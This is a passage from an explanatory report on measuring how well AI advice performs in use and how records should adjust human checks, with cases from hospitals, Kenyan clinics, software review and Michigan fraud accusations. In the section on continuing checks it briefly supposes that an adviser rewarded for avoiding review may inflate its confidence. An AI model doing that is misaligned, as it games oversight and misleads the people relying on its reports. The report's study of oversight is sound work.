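Ville's inequality, which the section on drift used for the pump adviser, limits how likely these gains are by luck. If every price were fair, a trader could have up to a 94% chance of being 6% ahead at some point, so FutureSearch's profit is almost no evidence of skill. For the developer's gain, the limit is about one in 55,000, assuming the developer added no more money along the way. Such a gain would be strong evidence of skill if the trader had been chosen in advance. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people heard about it because it was so large. Among a million traders making fair bets,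 up to 18 could do as well by luck.

### From forecasts to advice

Almost all of these questions are about what will happen. Someone who needs advice wants to know what will happen under each option, which requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a pump fails if the company repairs it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is working on a new test.

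Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose 10% of the pumps that the company repairs fail within a year, compared with 5% of those it leaves alone, because crews repair the pumps in the worst condition. An adviser that gave these figures would be perfectly calibrated. But a manager who read them as the effects of repair would conclude that repairs cause failures, and would stop repairing the pumps that need it most.

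## What have the records of AI advice in use shown?

Studies of AI advice in daily use have mostly measured things like whether experts approved of the advice or whether people accepted it, which are easier to determine than the effect of following it. Some studies cover tens of thousands of cases, but few report results for separate kinds of advice.

### A sepsis alarm in an American hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside evaluation that compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

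Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the researchers used, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alarms were false. Only 183 alarms, covering 7% of the sepsis cases, were for patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them antibiotics in time. That figure is a better guide to what the advice added than the 843.

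A second Michigan study, in 2024, suggested that the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time. When they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53%, barely better than chance.

The main results of the 2021 study grouped all the alarms together, so hospitals couldn't use them to tell which alarms to take more seriously. The results also couldn't show whether the alarms helped patients, partly because an alarm that leads to early treatment can look false afterwards. The hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused a large number of false alarms.

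Epic redesigned the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. The 2021 figures are a poor guide to the new version, and one hospital's results may not carry over to another.

### Fewer errors at clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes as they are written. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice that comes with it.

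In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

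The first column of figures below shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians with the tool. The others show how often doctors found an error after each final signal, including the signals that clinicians couldn't see:

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | Errors after red | Errors after yellow | Errors after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
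| Tests ordered | 10% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 13% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

In this record by class, the signals separated worse visits from better ones for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. The 95% interval for red alerts on tests runs from 20% to 41%, which implies only about 70 visits, so these alerts may have had some value that the study was too small to detect. Doctors still found treatment errors in a third of the visits marked green.

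The grades are uncertain. When two doctors graded the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in how well clinicians described their care rather than in the care itself. When two OpenAI models graded the same kind of notes, their grades showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 21.5%, both larger than the reduction in the doctors' grades. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already helped shape the notes. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

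### Little visible effect on health

The same study asked patients how they felt eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Patients' behaviour was an even worse measure of care. Patients who received medicines the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The first group may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. If Penda had judged the tool by how many patients went elsewhere, it could have counted better prescribing as a failure.

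A larger set of follow-up results came from a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports that the trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. Michigan Public (2026) reports that this trial also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

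Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The researchers put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

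Yet experts again preferred the care given with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, care given with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better grade for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Because the gap between expert grades and patients' health appeared within a single trial, differences between the two studies can't explain it.

### Why the grades and the health results differ

Much of the gap may come from the arithmetic of rare outcomes. In the first study, doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Suppose an error doubles a patient's chance of treatment failure, and 2% of patients fail overall when 57% of visits contain errors. Patients without an error then fail 1.27% of the time, and those with one fail 2.55% of the time. Cutting errors to 49% lowers the overall failure rate to

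0.51 × 1.27% + 0.49 × 2.55% = 1.9%

or one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that. This trial had fewer than 5,000 in each. The doubling is an assumption, but it shows how a tool could prevent many errors and still have no visible effect on health.

Many of the errors may also not have mattered. Most people with a minor infection recover whatever the clinician writes down, and some get worse despite good care. Agweyu and colleagues add that patients' health depends on many things besides the visit, that 14 days may have been too short, and that Penda's standards were already high. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could have shared what they learned.

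Clinicians' responses may also have weakened the effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda therefore has reason to suspect that many overrides were mistakes, but these figures are expert judgements of the advice and the responses, not patient outcomes.

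For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier period, July to September 2024, and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. The later figure of 4% isn't clear evidence of improvement, because Penda had redesigned the tool and the second review covered only red alerts.

The trial reported results for particular conditions, but often for very few patients. Only 59 patients received malaria drugs, for instance. The interval for the tool's effect on incorrect prescribing of these drugs runs from an 83% reduction in the odds to more than a tripling, which is too wide to show whether the tool's malaria advice can be trusted. The results for antibiotics, high blood pressure and child malnutrition showed no clear difference either.

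The one clear difference was in diabetes. Clinicians classed 50% of the relevant patients as at risk with the tool and 54% without it. They may have missed some at-risk patients when using the tool, but the researchers think the tool may instead have recognised that some patients already had the disease. It's impossible to tell which from the record. This one significant result could also be luck, because the researchers made many comparisons and didn't correct for them.

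### Software: what a merge measures

Software companies should find it easier to score advice, because they change their code often and many faults appear within days. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits for others to check. If a reviewer approves it, the team merges it into the main code, and someone can revert (undo) it if it causes trouble.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month. By then the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

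The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the company merged AI-written ones about as often as others. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

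A merge records that a person or program accepted the change. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes have a serious fault. Reviewers who read carefully catch six of them, so the company merges 94 changes, four of them faulty. If the reviewers stop reading, the company merges all 100, ten of them faulty, and the merge rate goes up because the checking got worse. The water company would make the same mistake if it counted how often engineers agreed with "keep running" without checking the pumps.

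Other evidence suggests that acceptance depends on more than quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that across 224 organisations, people reviewed pull requests with AI involvement less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers in open-source projects closed most joint human and AI pull requests without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that teams merged AI agents' pull requests faster than people's, and suggests that the agents' changes may be narrower and easier to check.

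In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize the many medical studies that treat a clinician's acceptance of advice as success. They point out that clinicians often take only part of a recommendation and that even wrong advice can prompt a useful test, neither of which a count of acceptances and rejections captures.

### Reverts and later fixes

Reverts come closer to being an outcome, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at He's company. But this share can fall while the number of reverts rises. If a team goes from 100 changes and 2 reverts a month to 310 changes and 4 reverts, the share drops from 2% to 1.3% even though the team undid twice as many changes.

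He and colleagues also report that, after the target was set, AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. A revert is a pull request that undoes earlier work, so this figure does not measure how often somebody later undid the AI's changes. To measure that, the company would have to trace each revert back to the change it removed.

The researchers also looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the same part of the code. A fix followed within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change. But a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often, so the developers seem simply to have been busier. The researchers couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and the seven-day window would have missed a fault that took three months to appear.

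The researchers sorted changes by type, using their titles and labels. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI. The figure was 2.1 for features and 1.9 for maintenance. These are counts of submitted work, so they don't show whether AI-written features break more often than AI-written fixes. The growth in fixes could mean that developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

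The company probably had enough changes for a detailed record. About 59,000 of its pull requests, or 30% of the total over the whole period, carried the AI label. If 1% of them had caused a serious fault, there would have been about 590 faults. The company could then have tested dozens of classes, by the earlier rule that eight expected failures are enough to reveal a doubled failure rate. But the researchers lacked the company's list of faults, with each one linked to the change that caused it.

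Other research is divided. He et al. cite studies in which AI-written code was more complex or needed more rewriting, but also a controlled experiment that found no extra difficulty for developers who later modified such code.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Public administration offers a case where the classes did have separate results. From 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. It worked from fixed rules rather than a language model, and for much of the time it could accuse people of fraud without anyone checking. The state later reviewed its accusations from the first two years:

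| Who decided | Accusations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The figures are strong evidence against relying on either kind of accusation. They are weaker evidence that human checking halved the error rate, because the cases that reached a person may have been different to begin with. The review also covered only people the agency had accused, so it couldn't show how much fraud the system missed.

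After a lawsuit, the state stopped the fully automatic accusations in 2015, about two years before it finished this count. By then, the agency had taken wages or tax refunds from some of the people it had wrongly accused. They could appeal, and a running count of successful appeals for each class could have exposed the problem much sooner.

### What regulators ask for after approval

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These reports can reveal a new danger, but they don't give an error rate because they don't include how many times the device gave advice. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of particular devices. In nonbinding draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, it encouraged makers to plan how they would monitor performance in use, and asked them to submit test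 results broken down by patient characteristics such as age and sex before approval. The rules don't cover some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice themselves.

The European Union's medical device rules require makers to collect data on their products throughout their use. For all but the lowest-risk class of device, they must also update a safety report at least every two years, or every year for riskier devices. The EU's AI Act also requires makers to monitor how high-risk AI systems perform over their lifetime.

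None of these rules contains a general requirement to report outcomes separately for each kind of recommendation. Results by age or sex can show that a device works badly for some patients, but not that its advice on tests is worse than its advice on treatment. Penda's study found that kind of difference in its alerts, which a single figure for the whole tool would have hidden.

### Did the results change how far people relied on the advice?

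| Case | Separate results by class | Results recorded | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | None in the headline figures | 2,552 stays with sepsis | Hospital switched it off after a flood of alarms |
| Penda, first study | Four parts of the visit, three signals | 5,666 graded visits | Penda urged clinicians to act on red alerts |
| Penda, trial | Several conditions | 196 treatment failures | Clinicians chose freely throughout |
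| Software company | Types of change, for volume only | No count of faults by cause | Company moved review from people to AI |
| Michigan fraud system | With and without human involvement | 62,784 accusations reviewed | State ended automatic accusations |

Recorded outcomes did not lead people to adjust their reliance class by class in any of these cases. The software company moved to automated review because its reviewers couldn't keep up.

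Penda came closest. During the first study, its managers noticed that clinicians were ignoring many red alerts, reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good. They then told each clinician how often their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and how that compared with colleagues. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for clinicians without the tool. But Penda urged clinicians to act on red alerts in general before it had the doctors' grades, which later provided no evidence that red alerts on tests identified worse care.

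Penda also has enough patients to learn more, with about 400,000 visits a year. At a failure rate of 2%, a kind of advice needs only about 400 patients to reach eight expected failures. Even a fairly rare kind would reach 400 patients within a year if Penda could follow up most patients. Penda could then detect a kind of advice for which failures had doubled, but not an improvement of one patient in 1,000.

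## How should a record change how far people rely on each class of advice?

None of the organisations in the last section had a rule for turning results into more or fewer checks. A simple rule is to check a recommendation when the harm the check can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × c × H > K

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, c is the share of errors that the check catches, H is the harm avoided by catching one error, and K is the cost of the check.

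Suppose the water company can have an engineer inspect a pump before anyone acts on the advice. An inspection costs £1,200 and catches 60% of errors. Under "keep running", catching an error means paying £4,000 for a repair instead of £80,000 for a failure, so H is £76,000. Inspections are then worthwhile if the error rate is above

K / (c × H) = 1,200 / (0.6 × 76,000) = 2.6%

For the other classes, suppose that crews found no fault in 12 of the 240 pumps they repaired and 2 of the 50 they replaced, but found faults at all ten stations they shut down. Each needless job wastes its full cost.

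| Class | Harm avoided | Break-even error rate | Observed rate | Upper limit | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running, 1% | £76,000 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | Fewer |
| Keep running, 4.5% | £76,000 | 2.6% | 7.5% | 11.3% | All |
| Repair | £4,000 | 50% | 5% | 8% | Fewer |
| Replace | £30,000 | 6.7% | 4% | 12% | No answer yet |
| Shut down | £2 million | 0.1% | 0% | 25.9% | All |

The upper limit is the highest error rate that the record doesn't rule out, as in the section on rare decisions.

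The company can inspect fewer of the 500 pumps at 1%, because even the upper limit is below the break-even rate. Dropping all 500 inspections would save £600,000 and, at the observed rate, cost about £274,000 in extra failures. But the margin is small. With eight failures instead of six, the upper limit would have been 2.9%, and the company would have had to keep inspecting.

The repair class has a higher error rate than the pumps at 1%, but it needs inspections less because a needless repair costs so little. The 200 pumps at 4.5% need more attention. Inspecting them all gains about £2,200 a pump after costs, slightly more than the £2,000 gained by repairing them all without inspection.

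For the replace class, an inspection is worth £720 at the observed error rate and about £2,200 at the upper limit, so the record doesn't show whether an inspection is worth its £1,200 cost. The company should keep inspecting until it has more results.

### Why the upper limit matters more when harm is large

After ten clean shutdowns, it is dangerous to rely on the observed error rate of zero. An inspection would be worth nothing at that rate, but about £311,000 if the error rate were at its upper limit of 25.9%. Dropping the inspections would save £12,000 a year at best and could lose £3.1 million. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 clean shutdowns to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, which would take 300 years.

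A company that only wanted the best average result would use its best estimate of the error rate rather than the upper limit. That estimate should include what the company knows from similar classes. At the 4% estimated by partial pooling, an inspection before a shutdown is worth £48,000, so the decision is the same as with the upper limit. The choice between estimate and limit matters most for classes like "replace", where the break-even rate lies between the two.

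Checking a recommendation can also cause a harmful delay. If a station is about to flood a street, the engineer may have to inspect it during the shutdown rather than before.

The error rate in the formula has to be the rate without the check. In the earlier example of motor advice, a company that used the recorded 2.8% instead of the true 10% would underestimate how much its engineers' checks were helping.

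A check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, accuracy fell from 75% to about 64%. So the company needs to measure how often its engineers reject good advice, and subtract the harm this does from the value of the check.

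### How much should one failure count?

Suppose the company isn't sure whether pumps rated at a 1% risk of failure really fail 1% of the time or 5%. A failure is five times as likely if the rate is 5%, so each failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 5. Each survival multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it takes about 39 survivals to cancel one failure.

When failures are rare, trust should therefore fall faster after a failure than it rises after a success, even with no extra penalty for failing. But a failure that the adviser's figures allowed for shouldn't reduce trust overall. One failure and 99 survivals multiply the odds that the higher rate is correct by 0.08, so after 100 such pumps the company should trust the 1% figure more than before.

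A company that prefers a simple score could add one point for each success and subtract w points for each failure. On average, the score rises as long as the failure rate is below 1/(1 + w). To make it level off at a break-even rate b, set

w = (1 − b) / b

which is 37 for a break-even rate of 2.6%. With w at 1.5, the score would keep rising until 40% of the pumps failed. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) used a weight of 1.5 in a more complicated model. Even for simulated robots that succeeded only 30% of the time, the total loss of trust was only about half the total gain.

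People can react strongly to a single failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), the average trust score for a construction robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. The score recovered to 65.6 when the robot showed a sad face and apologised, although an apology is no evidence that the next delivery will succeed. The water company should restore trust once someone has found and fixed the cause, or once enough new results are in.

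The order of failures can matter too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied how often AI agents checked a partner's work over eleven games. Within a few games, agents checked a partner with a clean record less often, but they regained trust only gradually in one that failed at the start. Two failures in a row generally affected checking more than two spread apart. That makes sense if consecutive failures suggest that something has changed, but not if both came from the same power cut.

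Restoring checks too soon is usually safer than restoring them too late. Each unnecessary inspection costs £1,200, but it produces evidence that can justify dropping the checks again. Refusing to use the adviser at all is harder to reverse, because the company then stops seeing how its advice would have turned out.

### Why some checks should continue

After the company relaxes its checks on a class of advice, it should still inspect a small random sample. The pumps or the adviser may change, and an adviser rewarded for avoiding review may inflate its confidence. Without inspections, the company would also stop learning how many errors its engineers can catch.

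The sample can be very small where the break-even rate is far above the observed one, because a rise to break-even would be easy to see. Inspecting 24 of the 240 repairs would cost £28,800 a year. Since an inspection catches only 60% of errors, these should find about one needless repair if the rate were still 5%, and about seven if it had risen to 50%, where checking every repair starts to pay.

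For the pumps at 1%, 50 inspections would be too few to show whether the failure rate had doubled. The company can instead count failures among all 500 pumps at no extra cost, and use the inspections mainly to learn what an engineer would have caught.

### DreamLedger

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DreamLedger*, built a system in which a record of this kind directly controls a robot's behaviour. The robot uses a world model, a program that predicts things the robot can't yet see, such as whether there is free space round a corner or where an object will end up after a push. The robot can act on the prediction or take time to check it first.

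DreamLedger works in four steps:

1. When the robot relies on a prediction, the system stores it with a fixed test of whether it came true.
2. Once the robot's sensors can see the result, the system marks the prediction right or wrong. It discards results that sensor error might explain.
3. It groups the results by operating condition, place and how far ahead the prediction looked. If a group has fewer than 25 results, it uses a broader one.
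4. Before the robot relies on a new prediction, the system estimates the chance that it is right from the group's history, usually combined with other signals from the model. If the estimate is too low, the robot takes a closer look or relies on a shorter prediction.

One way to set the threshold is to compare costs, as in the rule for inspections, except that looking is assumed to catch every error. If q is the chance that the prediction is right, the robot should rely on it when

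q > 1 − cost of looking / cost of a failed prediction

The researchers used this rule in a test on a real robot arm. Looking took 4.0 seconds and a failed prediction caused a delay of 21.7 seconds, so the threshold was 81.6%. For simulated drone flights, they instead chose a threshold of 75% from the results of earlier flights, aiming to keep failures to at most 20% of the predictions the drone relied on.

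In the drone flights with a weak world model, the system cut the number of failed predictions the drone relied on by 62%. The drone reached its goal in 68% of flights with or without the system. Refusing more predictions reduces reliance on bad ones even if the refusals are random, so Li and colleagues also compared the system with random refusal at the same rate. In a simulated pushing task, the predictions accepted under random refusal failed 4.8 percentage points more often than those the system accepted (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7), so the history was helping the system choose which predictions to refuse.

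The researchers could check the refusals only because they had a simulated robot act on a random sample of the refused predictions. In normal conditions, at the two stricter thresholds, 31–34% of the sampled predictions failed, compared with 17–21% of the predictions the system allowed. The system tended to refuse riskier predictions, but about two-thirds of those it refused would have been right.

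The test on the robot arm shows how a long clean record can delay the response to new failures. Predictions about cylinders had been right 53 times in a row when they began to fail. The success rate fell just below the threshold, to 53/65 (81.5%), only after 12 consecutive failures. By then the robot had one action left, and it didn't finish the task. If the system had used only the last 20 results, four failures would have been enough, though its estimates would have been noisier the rest of the time.

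Better refusals didn't clearly lead to better results. A real robot arm completed 18 of 21 tasks with DreamLedger, 20 of 21 when it trusted every prediction, and all 21 with random refusals. Part of the problem was a checking movement that sometimes stopped short of the object. After the researchers corrected it, DreamLedger completed 11 of 11. These samples are too small to rank the methods, but the early failures show that ordering a check is worthwhile only if the check itself works.

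The water company can copy the stored tests, the use of broader groups when records are thin, and the random sample of refused advice, but it gets results much more slowly. The robot learns most results within seconds and can collect thousands of them in simulation, while the company waits 90 days for each pump's result. DreamLedger also applies its threshold automatically, whereas an engineer who sees an adviser's record still has to decide what to do with it.

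### Do people learn from an adviser's record?

People can learn from a record if someone tells them promptly whether each piece of advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, with the AI model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. For each student, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

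In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the AI. On the last question, over 95% switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance. Students were easier to persuade because they had been unsure about the last question. Still, an AI that is always wrong about two-answer questions is as useful as one that is always right, since the student can just choose the other answer.

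In the paper's main results, people with feedback followed a previously helpful AI 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so the AI's past accuracy gave them no protection. The researchers had instructed the AI to be persuasive, and the model is now old, so these figures don't show how often ordinary advice misleads people.

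More practice may help people judge when to accept an AI's advice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judged whether an overconfident AI was right and got feedback on each answer. Their acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 62% early on to 19% later, while they still accepted 92% of the right ones. They also partly learned to read an AI's signals in reverse when its confidence was misleading, which cut their acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 35%.

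Experience without feedback didn't make people's judgements of an AI better calibrated in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of skin-lesion diagnosis by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026). The researchers told 418 members of the British public how accurate the AI was overall and showed each person 15 of its diagnoses, with a reliability score for each, but didn't reveal the correct diagnoses. A warning that small changes to a photograph could alter the AI's answer helped participants judge individual cases, but not the system as a whole.

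Probabilities for individual cases may help people catch an AI's errors, but the evidence is weak. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI's probabilities agreed with 75.8% of its correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. People who saw written explanations instead agreed with 84.2% and recovered from 16.2%. The differences between the study's groups weren't statistically significant.

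### Trust can move without judgement improving

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave doctors 30 cases to diagnose with a simulated AI and told them the correct diagnosis after each. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Each group had only about 20 doctors. The AI's underlying accuracy didn't change during the study, so a doctor whose trust rose or fell after a run of results was often responding to luck.

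Srinivasan and Thomason reduced these errors by giving reasons against the advice when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. The water company could do something similar by showing engineers the adviser's full record for that class, so that they don't judge it mainly by last week's failure. The company would need to test whether this works, since a display can change how often people follow advice without helping them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people accepted correct advice more often with one interface than with another (77.4% against 67.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

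How much people say they trust an adviser isn't a good measure of how much they rely on it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) found only a weak correlation between the two among 300 people who used an AI to predict which students would drop out. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance did.

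*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases where feedback doesn't change what people say they believe, changes it too little, or changes it without changing what they do. The last seems to have happened in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students with the always-wrong AI rated it as often incorrect, yet most still followed it on the final question. This is a good reason for the company to write its inspection rule into its procedures, so that an engineer doesn't have to remember the record and resist a persuasive explanation every time.

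### Checking without seeing the advice

Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always keep people from being swayed by it. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people who decided first and could then change their minds accepted more wrong advice than those who saw the AI's answer immediately.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger version. A person and an AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this by combining answers from ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

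The gain came mostly from accepting correct advice more often. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. The second person was worse at rejecting wrong advice, doing so only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for the people who had disagreed with it. The method worked because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and it could do harm in a class of advice where the adviser is usually wrong.

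The water company could try this on its "replace" advice, because its record doesn't yet show whether to keep inspecting. In the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. At those rates, 50 replacements a year would require 11 to 25 extra opinions.

### More than acceptance or rejection

Most of these experiments count whether a person accepted or rejected the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues object that the AI's task is often only part of what the person is trying to do. An accurate diagnosis is of little use if it appears after the doctor has ordered treatment. They want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but also to test advice in realistic work and measure whether it helps people reach their goals.

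*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) shows how much a yes/no count of whether people followed advice can miss. In the study, 400 South Korean employees received AI recommendations while choosing investments for their pensions. Those who changed their portfolios typically made only about half of the recommended change, and also made changes unrelated to the advice. The advice changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on how well they were rewarded for that risk.

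If the adviser recommends cutting a pump's load by 40% and the engineer cuts it by 20%, the company should record the 20% cut rather than mark the advice "accepted" or "rejected". A pump failure after the smaller cut would not be a fair test of the recommended 40% cut.
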